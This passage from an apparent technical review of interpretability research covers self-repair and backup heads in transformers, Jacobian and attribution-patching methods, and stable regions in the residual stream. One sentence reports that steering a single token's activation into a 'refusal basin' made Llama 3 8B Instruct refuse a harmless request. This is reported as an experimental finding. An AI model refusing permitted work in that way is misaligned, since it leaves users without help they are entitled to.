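| 1.00 | −0.500 | 0 |
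| 1.02 | −0.310 | 0.190 |
| 1.05 | −0.025 | 0.475 |
| 1.08 | +0.260 | 0.760 |

A 5% change in scale hides almost all of the loss, and an 8% change overcorrects it. The rescaling stretches all the logits, so it helps the correct token only by widening its existing lead.

The choice of ablation affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda examined head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

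They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This rough figure covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects, and they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. Rescaling can also contribute much less. In a task where models judged statements true or false, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling.

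### Repair by anti-erasure

The other mechanism involves components that normally counteract the ablated one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net increase of 0.3. Ablating the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the formula for self-repair, the later component has repaired 0.7, although it has only stopped subtracting. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

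Individual neurons in the final MLP layer do some of this repair. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most for ablating head 10.11 on a given token had usually been lowering the correct logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset 10% of one head's direct effect. The strongest neurons differ between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the layer's neurons also changed a little, in directions that partly cancelled out, so the few strongest neurons don't explain all of the repair.

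Attention heads, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, can do the same. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) followed the process in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. The suppression weakened with each removal and had almost disappeared by the tenth, while the net response of the backup heads grew.

### Conditional co-ablation

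To find backups systematically, *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares each component's effect before and after removing a known set of components. In the main test, the known set is the three name movers in the IOI circuit, and the candidates are the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small.

1. **Intact run.** The experimenter runs the model on 96 prompts and saves its logits, $z$.
2. **Candidate ablated.** With the name movers in place, the experimenter sets the output of one candidate *u* to zero and saves the logits, $z_u$. The candidate's ordinary effect is $z - z_u$.
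3. **Primary set ablated.** The experimenter restores the candidate, sets all three name movers to zero and saves $z_P$.
4. **Both ablated.** The experimenter removes the candidate as well and saves $z_{P,u}$. Its effect in the damaged model is $z_P - z_{P,u}$.
5. **Comparison.** The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = V(z_P - z_{P,u}) - V(z - z_u)$$

*V* is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact run and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities the same. The subtraction in step 5 keeps heads from ranking highly just because they were already important. The change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all the Möbius terms linking it to the removed heads, so the method includes interactions of every order but cannot separate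 them.

The study checked the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had named. It scored the match with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
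| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing three other heads, matched to the name movers | about 0.40 |

For the last row, the study drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage caused, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the high score is not simply a result of damaging the model. It is not a result of rescaling either, because the score rose to 0.983 when the study held the normalization scales at their intact values.

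The ranking is less useful as a shortlist than you might expect from its score of 0.941, since its top eight heads include only four of the eight backups and its top 20 include six. Some rankings based on the intact model also score much higher than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes rise and fall with those of the name movers scores 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the indirect object scores 0.96, but this requires already knowing what name movers do.

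The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms. The study removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, each in three kinds of prompt, and compared the scores with how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

### The freezing test

The backups matter far more once the name movers are gone. In the intact model, the logit difference in this experiment was 2.57, and zero ablation lowered it as follows:

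| Heads ablated | Sum of separate damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. We cannot tell from these numbers whether the backups increase their output after the name movers are ablated or were already doing enough. Ablating the name movers alone leaves a logit difference of 2.29. Also freezing the eight backups at their intact outputs lowers it by a further 0.57, to 1.72. Without the backups' response, losing the name movers would therefore have lowered the logit difference by about 0.85 instead of 0.28. At least part of the compensation is preemption, in which the backups increase their output when the name movers are lost. Removing the backups completely lowers the logit difference more than freezing them does, so their normal output also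 contributes.

But the eight backups account for only part of the compensation. The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference. When they are removed, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39. Those 133 heads therefore make up about as much of the loss as the backups do. They include the negative name movers, so some of their change is probably anti-erasure.

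This also makes the freezing test harder to interpret. Freezing eight heads picked by a gradient-based score lowered the logit difference by 1.36, more than twice as much as freezing the documented backups, even though none of the eight was a documented backup. Freezing prevents backups from taking over, but it also prevents suppressing heads from reducing their suppression, so a large drop shows that the frozen heads compensate for damage but not which kind of compensation is involved.

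### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that some backups are impossible to detect from the usual measurements on an intact model. The proof constructs a small model with a primary signal *q*, a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*. The signal *q* is 1 when the primary works and 0 when an experimenter has removed it. Both *b* and *n* have an activation of 1. The logits are

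$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of *b*, and *w* is a fixed direction that favours the right answer. Component *n* does not appear in the formula at all.

While the primary works, *q* is 1, so the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$. Ablating either *b* or *n* changes nothing. The derivative of the logits with respect to $a_b$ is (1 − *q*)*w*, which is zero, and the derivative for *n* is also zero. Since *b* and *n* also have the same activation, any score computed only from activation, derivative and ablation effect must be equal for both.

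Once the primary is removed, *q* is 0 and the bracket equals $a_b$. Ablating *b* now removes *w* completely, while ablating *n* still changes nothing. Conditional co-ablation gives *b* a positive score and *n* a score of zero.

The bracket multiplies out to *q* + $a_b$ − *q*$a_b$, the smooth version of OR from the section on single perturbations. This expression is symmetric in the primary and the backup, and the backup's activation is 1 throughout. The proof therefore describes overdetermination at least as well as preemption. Freezing *b* in this model would have no effect, because its activation never changes.

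The result also applies only to scores that use these three measurements of each component. It does not rule out a score based on attention patterns or weights, which may differ between *b* and *n*. The real backups are also not perfectly dormant, since they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model.

### Do the backup heads respond?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the eight heads one at a time and found that most of the four that resemble name movers hardly respond. They measured how far the logit difference falls when they replace each head, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers already replaced:

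| Head | Behaviour | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the subject's second mention | 0.336 | 0.364 |
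| 11.2 | Attends more to the subject's first mention | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers work. More than half of the total growth comes from head 11.2, which lowers performance in the intact model.

The eight heads can still stand out clearly from the rest as a group, as they do in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, even if three of them do not respond strongly. Wang and colleagues also selected the heads by how large their effect was after the knockout, not by how much it grew, so a head with a small, steady effect could qualify as a backup. The two studies agree on head 10.6, the example that *Conditional Co-Ablation* singles out, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21.

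Some disagreement remains. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them places all eight heads in the top 20, which suggests that even the three steady heads change by this measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace each head's output with its output from a sentence about other people, while the main experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses zeros. This difference is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because the ranking scored 0.961 when *Conditional Co-Ablation* inserted activations from other prompts, although it used the same inserted value for every prompt.

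A likelier explanation is that the two studies measure the output differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues record only the preference for one name over the other, whereas *Conditional Co-Ablation* records changes across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect measured across the vocabulary lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head that came to promote both names equally would score highly in *Conditional Co-Ablation* but show no change in the table above. Neither study applied both measures to the same ablations, which would settle the matter.

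### A learned function or a by-product?

Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair follows from the arithmetic of normalization, though they had first assumed, as the word "repair" suggests, that the network had learned to cope with damage. Ablation can also create internal states that no input produces, and training never prepared the network for these. McGrath and colleagues' results are hard to explain as something learned in training, because they found self-repair in models trained without dropout, where no component is ever removed.

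Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation was there before the damage. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons (the core) carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved the core neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed at each step. If the dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false and −1 when its signal is inverted, the contribution of a component *r* is roughly

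$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Components whose reading weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components always counteract the core, and that ablation only stops them from doing so. In GPT-2 small, they report the same pattern for seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach.

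The straight line is good evidence against a switch that turns on at some level of damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also found no switch in the IOI circuit. When the experimenters weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' output rose by nearly equal amounts, to 15% above normal. But a straight line does not rule out a backup, because two components with the same slope of −0.5 can play different roles. A component with an own value of −0.5 contributes −1 in the intact model and −0.5 when the core's signal is gone, so it was opposing the core all along. A component with an own value of 0.5 contributes nothing at first and 0.5 after the loss, as a dormant backup would. Only the contribution in the intact model distinguishes them. By that test, head 11.2 behaves as Ahmad and colleagues describe, while head 10.2 looks more like a backup.

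Rushing and Nanda suggest how real backups could arise without any training for damage. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name when the stream contains a signal that one is needed. The earliest of them copies the name and cancels the signal, so the later ones do not respond. If an experimenter removes the early head, the signal persists and a later head copies the name instead. On this account, repair is a side effect of the network learning to share a task among several heads.

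Some of their observations support this. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation, so their copying is not limited to replacing ablated heads. They also start copying names on the IOI task when they receive the same residual stream that the name movers read. In GPT-2 medium, adding the output of head 21.1 back into its own input reduces its direct effect, which is consistent with the head detecting that its task is already done.

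The hypothesis does not fit every component. Previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, although Rushing and Nanda offer this only as an informal observation. The path experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also counts against the simplest version, in which a backup reads the cancelled signal directly from the primary head's output. In Pythia-410M, removing the retrieval heads' output from everything downstream made the backup heads contribute more, but removing it only from the direct input to selected later heads did not. Whatever activates these backups therefore probably reaches them through other components.

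## Small and large perturbations: linear response and plateaus

Most of the experiments so far replace or delete a component's whole output. An experimenter can instead change the output by a tiny amount and use calculus to compute the responses to all such changes without a separate run for each. However, the response to a tiny change can be a poor predictor of the response to a large one.

### The Jacobian

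Let *x* be the state of the residual stream at one point in the network and *y* its state at a later point. The Jacobian is the table of first-order responses of *y* to *x*:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad y(x+\delta) \approx y(x) + J\delta$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the Jacobian is the rate at which the *i*-th number in *y* changes as the *j*-th number in *x* changes. In the linear response regime, multiplying the Jacobian by a push to *x* gives approximately the change in *y*, so doubling the push doubles the response. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian for one token position has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses each layer's Jacobian as a local linear description of the layer. The Jacobian across several layers is the product of the Jacobians of the single layers.

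The entries are local, so they hold only near the state at which they are computed. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 and unit B computes max(0, A − 3).

| Push on A | Activation of A | Activation of B | Response of B predicted from the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The derivative of B with respect to A is zero at the starting point, so the Jacobian shows no coupling, although increasing A by 4 raises B from 0 to 2. The derivative can also overstate an effect. If A starts at 4, the derivative is 1, which predicts that lowering A by 4 will lower B by 4, but B falls by only 1, to zero.

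The dormant backup in the previous section also had a derivative of zero, but a larger perturbation, which would expose unit A, would not expose the backup. While the primary component works, perturbing the backup has no effect at any size, so exposing it requires a second perturbation elsewhere.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from one backward pass. A backward pass is the calculation that networks use in training, and it gives the derivative of a single output number with respect to every activation at once. If *M* is that output number, such as the logit difference, and a patch would change a component's activation from *a* to *a* + δ, then the true effect and the estimate are

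$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate extends the slope at *a* in a straight line over the whole distance δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M* with respect to the activation. The formula for INT had the same form, but with the displacement of the bypass in place of the second δ. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, so it matters mainly for large patches.

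Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the network downstream of the patched neuron rather than from the neuron's own non-linear function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature left an error of more than 750%, which is worse than no correction. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a neuron alone whether its estimate is reliable.

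Zhang and Wang instead compute the quadratic term for the whole path, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. If this term is as large as the estimate, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. For large patches, they divide the path from *a* to *a* + δ into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

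The two-unit example shows why dividing a push into steps can matter more than adding the quadratic term. B has no slope or curvature at the starting point, so a one-step estimate is zero even with the quadratic term. If an experimenter divides the push of 4 into five steps of 0.8, the last two steps start beyond the threshold, where the slope is 1, and the estimate is 1.6, close to the true response of 2.

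*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) takes a different approach, which relies on attribution patching's errors having a pattern. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to be similar from one prompt to the next. Exact patches on a few components could therefore reveal these recurring errors.

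For a single prompt, the correction works as follows.

1. **Estimates.** One backward pass gives an estimate for every component.
2. **Sample.** The experimenter patches a small sample of components exactly, drawn evenly from those with small, medium and large estimates.
3. **Shift.** The median error in the sample is added to the estimates of all components that remain unmeasured.
4. **Checks.** The rest of the budget goes on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

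With 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be even, because when Zhang and colleagues computed the shift from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

They also learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts and used it to correct average effects on new prompts. For attention heads, this cut the error by 75 to 79% on factual completions in two Qwen models. But it raised the error by 52% on IOI in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, so typical errors learned on some prompts do not always apply to others.

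Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of activation patching, which would still depend on whether the experimenter starts from the clean or the corrupted run.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic uses the Jacobian to read a model's intermediate states. Its *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the team computes

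$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. This produces one matrix per layer, which converts any activation $h_\ell$ into scores for the words in the vocabulary:

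$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Without $J_\ell$, the formula is the logit lens, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer.

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to express a concept and how it uses that concept in that prompt. Averaging Jacobians over many prompts keeps the general tendency but removes most of the prompt-specific use. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2.3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1.7 in the other half. The average response is only 0.3, which doesn't show the much stronger context-dependent coupling.

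This makes the lens better suited to reading concepts than to finding couplings. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads' position signal favours "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another, so its effects on the two names would probably cancel when averaged.

The lens can reveal concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readout at intermediate layers included "halfway" and "done". The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

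The lens also applies a first-order response to a whole activation rather than to a small perturbation. Its scores therefore rank likely words but don't predict what removing the activation would do. Anthropic tested the effect of removal separately by suppressing the representations that the lens identifies. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

### Plateaus and stable regions

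A response curve plots the response against the size of the perturbation. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues measured such curves in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. They saved the residual stream activations *A* and *B* of two prompts, after the first layer and at the last token. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replacing *A* with *A* + α(*B* − *A*) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final residual stream moved.

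One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes barely affect the output, and that prompts with different continuations tend to lie in different regions.

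Each curve is divided by the total change between the two prompts. The straight line for a pair of similar prompts may therefore describe a small change overall, and the flat parts of the other curves are flat only compared with the jump.

Training seems to create the regions. Models with random weights gave almost straight curves, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. The regions are much larger than the pieces into which individual neurons divide the space. On a path that seemed to cross a single boundary, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates in the last layer changed sign, so most of these switches evidently made little difference to the output.

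In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how the layers stretch and compress the space around real activations. They rotated an activation in a circle, which keeps its length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers moved as the angle changed. The output moved slowly near the real activation and fastest when the rotation reached about 90 degrees.

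Circles through two real activations had a barrier between the two, where the output changed quickly. Pairs of artificial activations with the same average and correlations usually had no barrier. Barrier height distinguished real from artificial pairs with a ROC-AUC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. Finlayson and colleagues describe the regions where the output changed slowly as basins that attract nearby activations, so that later layers undo small errors.

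This suggests that steering works by carrying an activation across a boundary. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lie in different basins along the same direction. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. When Finlayson and colleagues steered a model from English to Chinese, they set the steering strength separately for each activation, just high enough to move it into the Chinese basin. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did.

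### Feature-specific error correction

If networks correct errors, they must have some way to distinguish errors from information. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature adds some noise to the others. A network that computes with such features should respond more readily to a push along one feature's direction than to a push of the same size along a mixture of feature directions.

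Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation *a* towards a direction *d* by an angle α:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of *d* perpendicular to *a*. The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so changes in length cannot explain differences between directions. The two researchers rotated the activation at layer 2 and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts.

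They call the smallest angle at which the response exceeds a threshold the plateau-breaking angle. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half of the largest response that both directions can reach on their own. To compare pure directions with mixtures, they fitted the formula

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

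where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, α is that of the mixture, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. An exponent *p* of 2 means that a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is. A larger exponent means that a mixture needs a bigger push.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval |
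|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (for example, "He ran home" minus "She ran home", averaged over many pairs) | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO (found by searching for the largest downstream effect) | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
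| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The first three rows are candidates for real features and the last three are controls. The fourth row is the most demanding control because its directions are also differences between real activations and lack only a shared meaning. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result held in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their finding of stable regions.

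The effect is consistent but small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) × sin α₁. At the median contrastive exponent of 2.3, the mixture needs a push about 5% larger than a pure direction does. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, the push would have to be 41% larger.

The true effect may be stronger if the tested directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But a high exponent does not prove that a direction is a feature, because in preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents, the researchers found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus could come from general robustness,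 or from a tendency to return activations to the region that real inputs occupy, instead of from a mechanism that detects individual features.

The exponent also helps distinguish plateaus from linear response. If the network responded linearly, the size of its response would be the length of *J*δ, and perturbations with equal effects would form an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. An exponent above 2 therefore reflects the network's response to perturbations too large for the Jacobian at the original activation to describe.

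### Growth and decay with depth

Other researchers have followed perturbations from layer to layer. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changes in the direction of the residual stream with changes in its length. They rotated the vectors in Pythia-410M in random directions or stretched and shrank them, and matched the two so that both moved each vector by the same distance. With a distance of 5, roughly a quarter of a typical vector's length, they measured these displacements:

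| Layer | Change of direction | Change of length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| 23 | 123.8 | 38.9 |

Displacements from changes of direction grew 24.8 times, and those from changes of length grew 7.8 times. However, Vardhan and Teja perturbed every layer from 8 to 15, so the first part of this growth includes the effect of repeated perturbations. After the last perturbation, the two displacements grew by similar factors, 3.4 and 3.1, so most of the difference arose in the layers being perturbed. Part of the growth may also occur because activations themselves usually get longer with depth.

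Normalization explains why a network might treat the two changes differently. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the Jacobian of RMSNorm, the version in many recent models:

$$J = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

*S* is the root mean square of the entries of *x*. The bracket removes the part of a small perturbation that points along *x*, so the next attention or MLP layer does not respond to a small change in the length of *x*. The change remains in the residual stream, where it alters the weight of the existing contents relative to what later layers add.

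Jaca and colleagues also tracked much smaller perturbations through a network. In their main experiments, they shifted the token embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by a distance *r* of 0.00025 to 0.0005. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. They call the middle part a plateau, but it is a plateau over depth, unlike a stable region, where the output hardly changes as the perturbation gets larger.

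In the middle layers, the disturbance was proportional to *r* raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the push therefore multiplied the disturbance by 1.99, almost exactly the factor of 2 that linear response predicts. For even smaller pushes, rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic hid the pattern.

A perturbation that grows inside the network doesn't necessarily do more damage to the answer. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) imitated hardware faults by flipping a single bit in an activation. Phi-3.5-mini answered 85.2% of the questions in a science test correctly without a fault, 81.3 to 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks, and 80.2 to 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three.

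Huang and colleagues conclude that later layers correct errors from earlier ones. Faults in the last blocks cause only one or two percentage points more loss than earlier faults, so most of the damage occurred regardless of where the fault was. Still, early faults did slightly less harm even though they had more layers in which to grow. A displacement can grow in directions that hardly affect the answer.

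### Can a plateau be linear?

A proportional response may seem to contradict the plateaus, where the network hardly responds at all until it reaches a boundary. But the studies perturb different places by very different amounts and measure different things:

| Study | Place of the push | Size | What is measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | Token embeddings | At most 0.0005 in the main experiments | Distance in the middle layers | Proportional |
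| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Layer 2, last token | Rotations up to and past a boundary | Distance at the second-to-last layer | Nearly flat, then rising |
| Janiak and colleagues | After layer 1, last token | Up to full replacement | Distance at the last layer | Flat, jump, flat |
| Vardhan and Teja | Layers 8 to 15, all tokens | About a quarter of the vector's length | Distance at later layers | Growth |

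An exponent near 1 describes the shape of a response curve but not how steep it is. Take an S-shaped curve that rises from about 0 to 1, with its boundary at a push of 0.5:

$$R(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(s-0.5)}}$$

| Push | Change in *R* |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000009 |
| 0.002 | 0.0000019 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Between the first two rows, the response doubles when the push doubles, which gives an exponent of 1.01, but the curve is almost flat there. Extending the initial slope to a push of 1 would give a predicted response of 0.0009, about a thousand times too small. A response can therefore be linear on a plateau, so the exponent of 0.993 is not evidence against stable regions.

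The slopes are harder to reconcile. Jaca and colleagues found that small disturbances grew in the early layers, which looks unlike error correction. But they measured the response in the middle of the network, while the plateau studies measured it near the end, after the layers where Jaca and colleagues saw disturbances shrink. None of these studies increased one kind of disturbance from 0.0005 to beyond a boundary while using the same measurement throughout. Such an experiment would show directly whether a nearly flat, linear stretch comes before the jump.

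The choice of measurement can also create a plateau. Jaca and colleagues let the model generate text after each tiny perturbation, always choosing the most likely token. In about 90% of cases, the text at first matched the unperturbed text, although the hidden states already differed. Eventually one token changed, and the two texts then diverged quickly. Measuring only the text would have shown no response until that token changed.

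### What a response curve adds to a single dose

Suppose removing a component lowers the logit difference by 0.5. At least three kinds of curve fit this result. If the response is proportional, removing half of the component's output lowers the logit difference by 0.25. If the response stays flat up to a threshold, removing half may have no effect. If the response saturates early, removing half may already lower the logit difference by the full 0.5. Measuring the effect of one partial removal is enough to tell these three apart.

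The size of a perturbation can change how strong a coupling appears. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the two DNABERT-2 rows instead of deleting them, nearly all of the interaction between the rows disappeared. Either measurement alone would give a misleading idea of how strongly the rows depend on each other in a working network.

The dose also affects comparisons between perturbations. Vardhan and Teja measured how much their two kinds of change raised Pythia-410M's prediction error:

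| Distance moved | Change of direction | Change of length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 | 1.4 |

At a distance of 1, direction seems to matter 43 times as much as length. At a distance of 20, the two matter nearly equally, largely because the damage from changing direction has levelled off. An experimenter who tested only one distance could mistake the ratio at that distance for a general property of the model.

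Testing more perturbation sizes cannot make up for a narrow choice of measurement or model. On a test of subject-verb agreement, changes of length at a distance of 5 lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changes of direction lowered it only to 87.9%. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, even the pattern for prediction error reversed, with small changes of length doing about five times as much damage as changes of direction.

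A bend in the curve shows how large a push must be before the network responds differently, but not which component is responsible. To find that component, the experimenter has to repeat the sweep while holding candidate components at their original outputs and check whether the bend disappears.

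## When the perturbation creates the coupling it reports

Researchers who alter component A and see component B change usually conclude that A influences B in normal operation. The experiment alone shows only that the altered A changes B. The conclusion needs four more premises:

1. The altered state is one that the network could reach on a real input.
2. The effect travels by the route that the network normally uses.
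3. The effect is larger than any change of that size at that place would cause.
4. The measure tracks the behaviour that the researchers want to explain.

Where one of them fails, the response may be a product of the experiment.

### States that no input produces

Divergence is the distance between an altered internal state and the states the network reaches on real inputs. Activation patching can cause divergence even though it inserts real activations, because they come from a different input than the rest of the state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's activations for one class fill a disc of radius *r*, and two of them lie at (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) from its centre. Copying the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) into (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r*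 from the centre and outside the disc. With enough patches, the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the coordinate axes.

They also measured divergence in three common methods. One adds the difference between two class averages to an activation, and another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns one or a few directions in the activation. Swapping only the part along these directions should make the model answer as if one fact about the input had changed. In all three methods, the altered activations differed from real ones more than real activations differed from each other.

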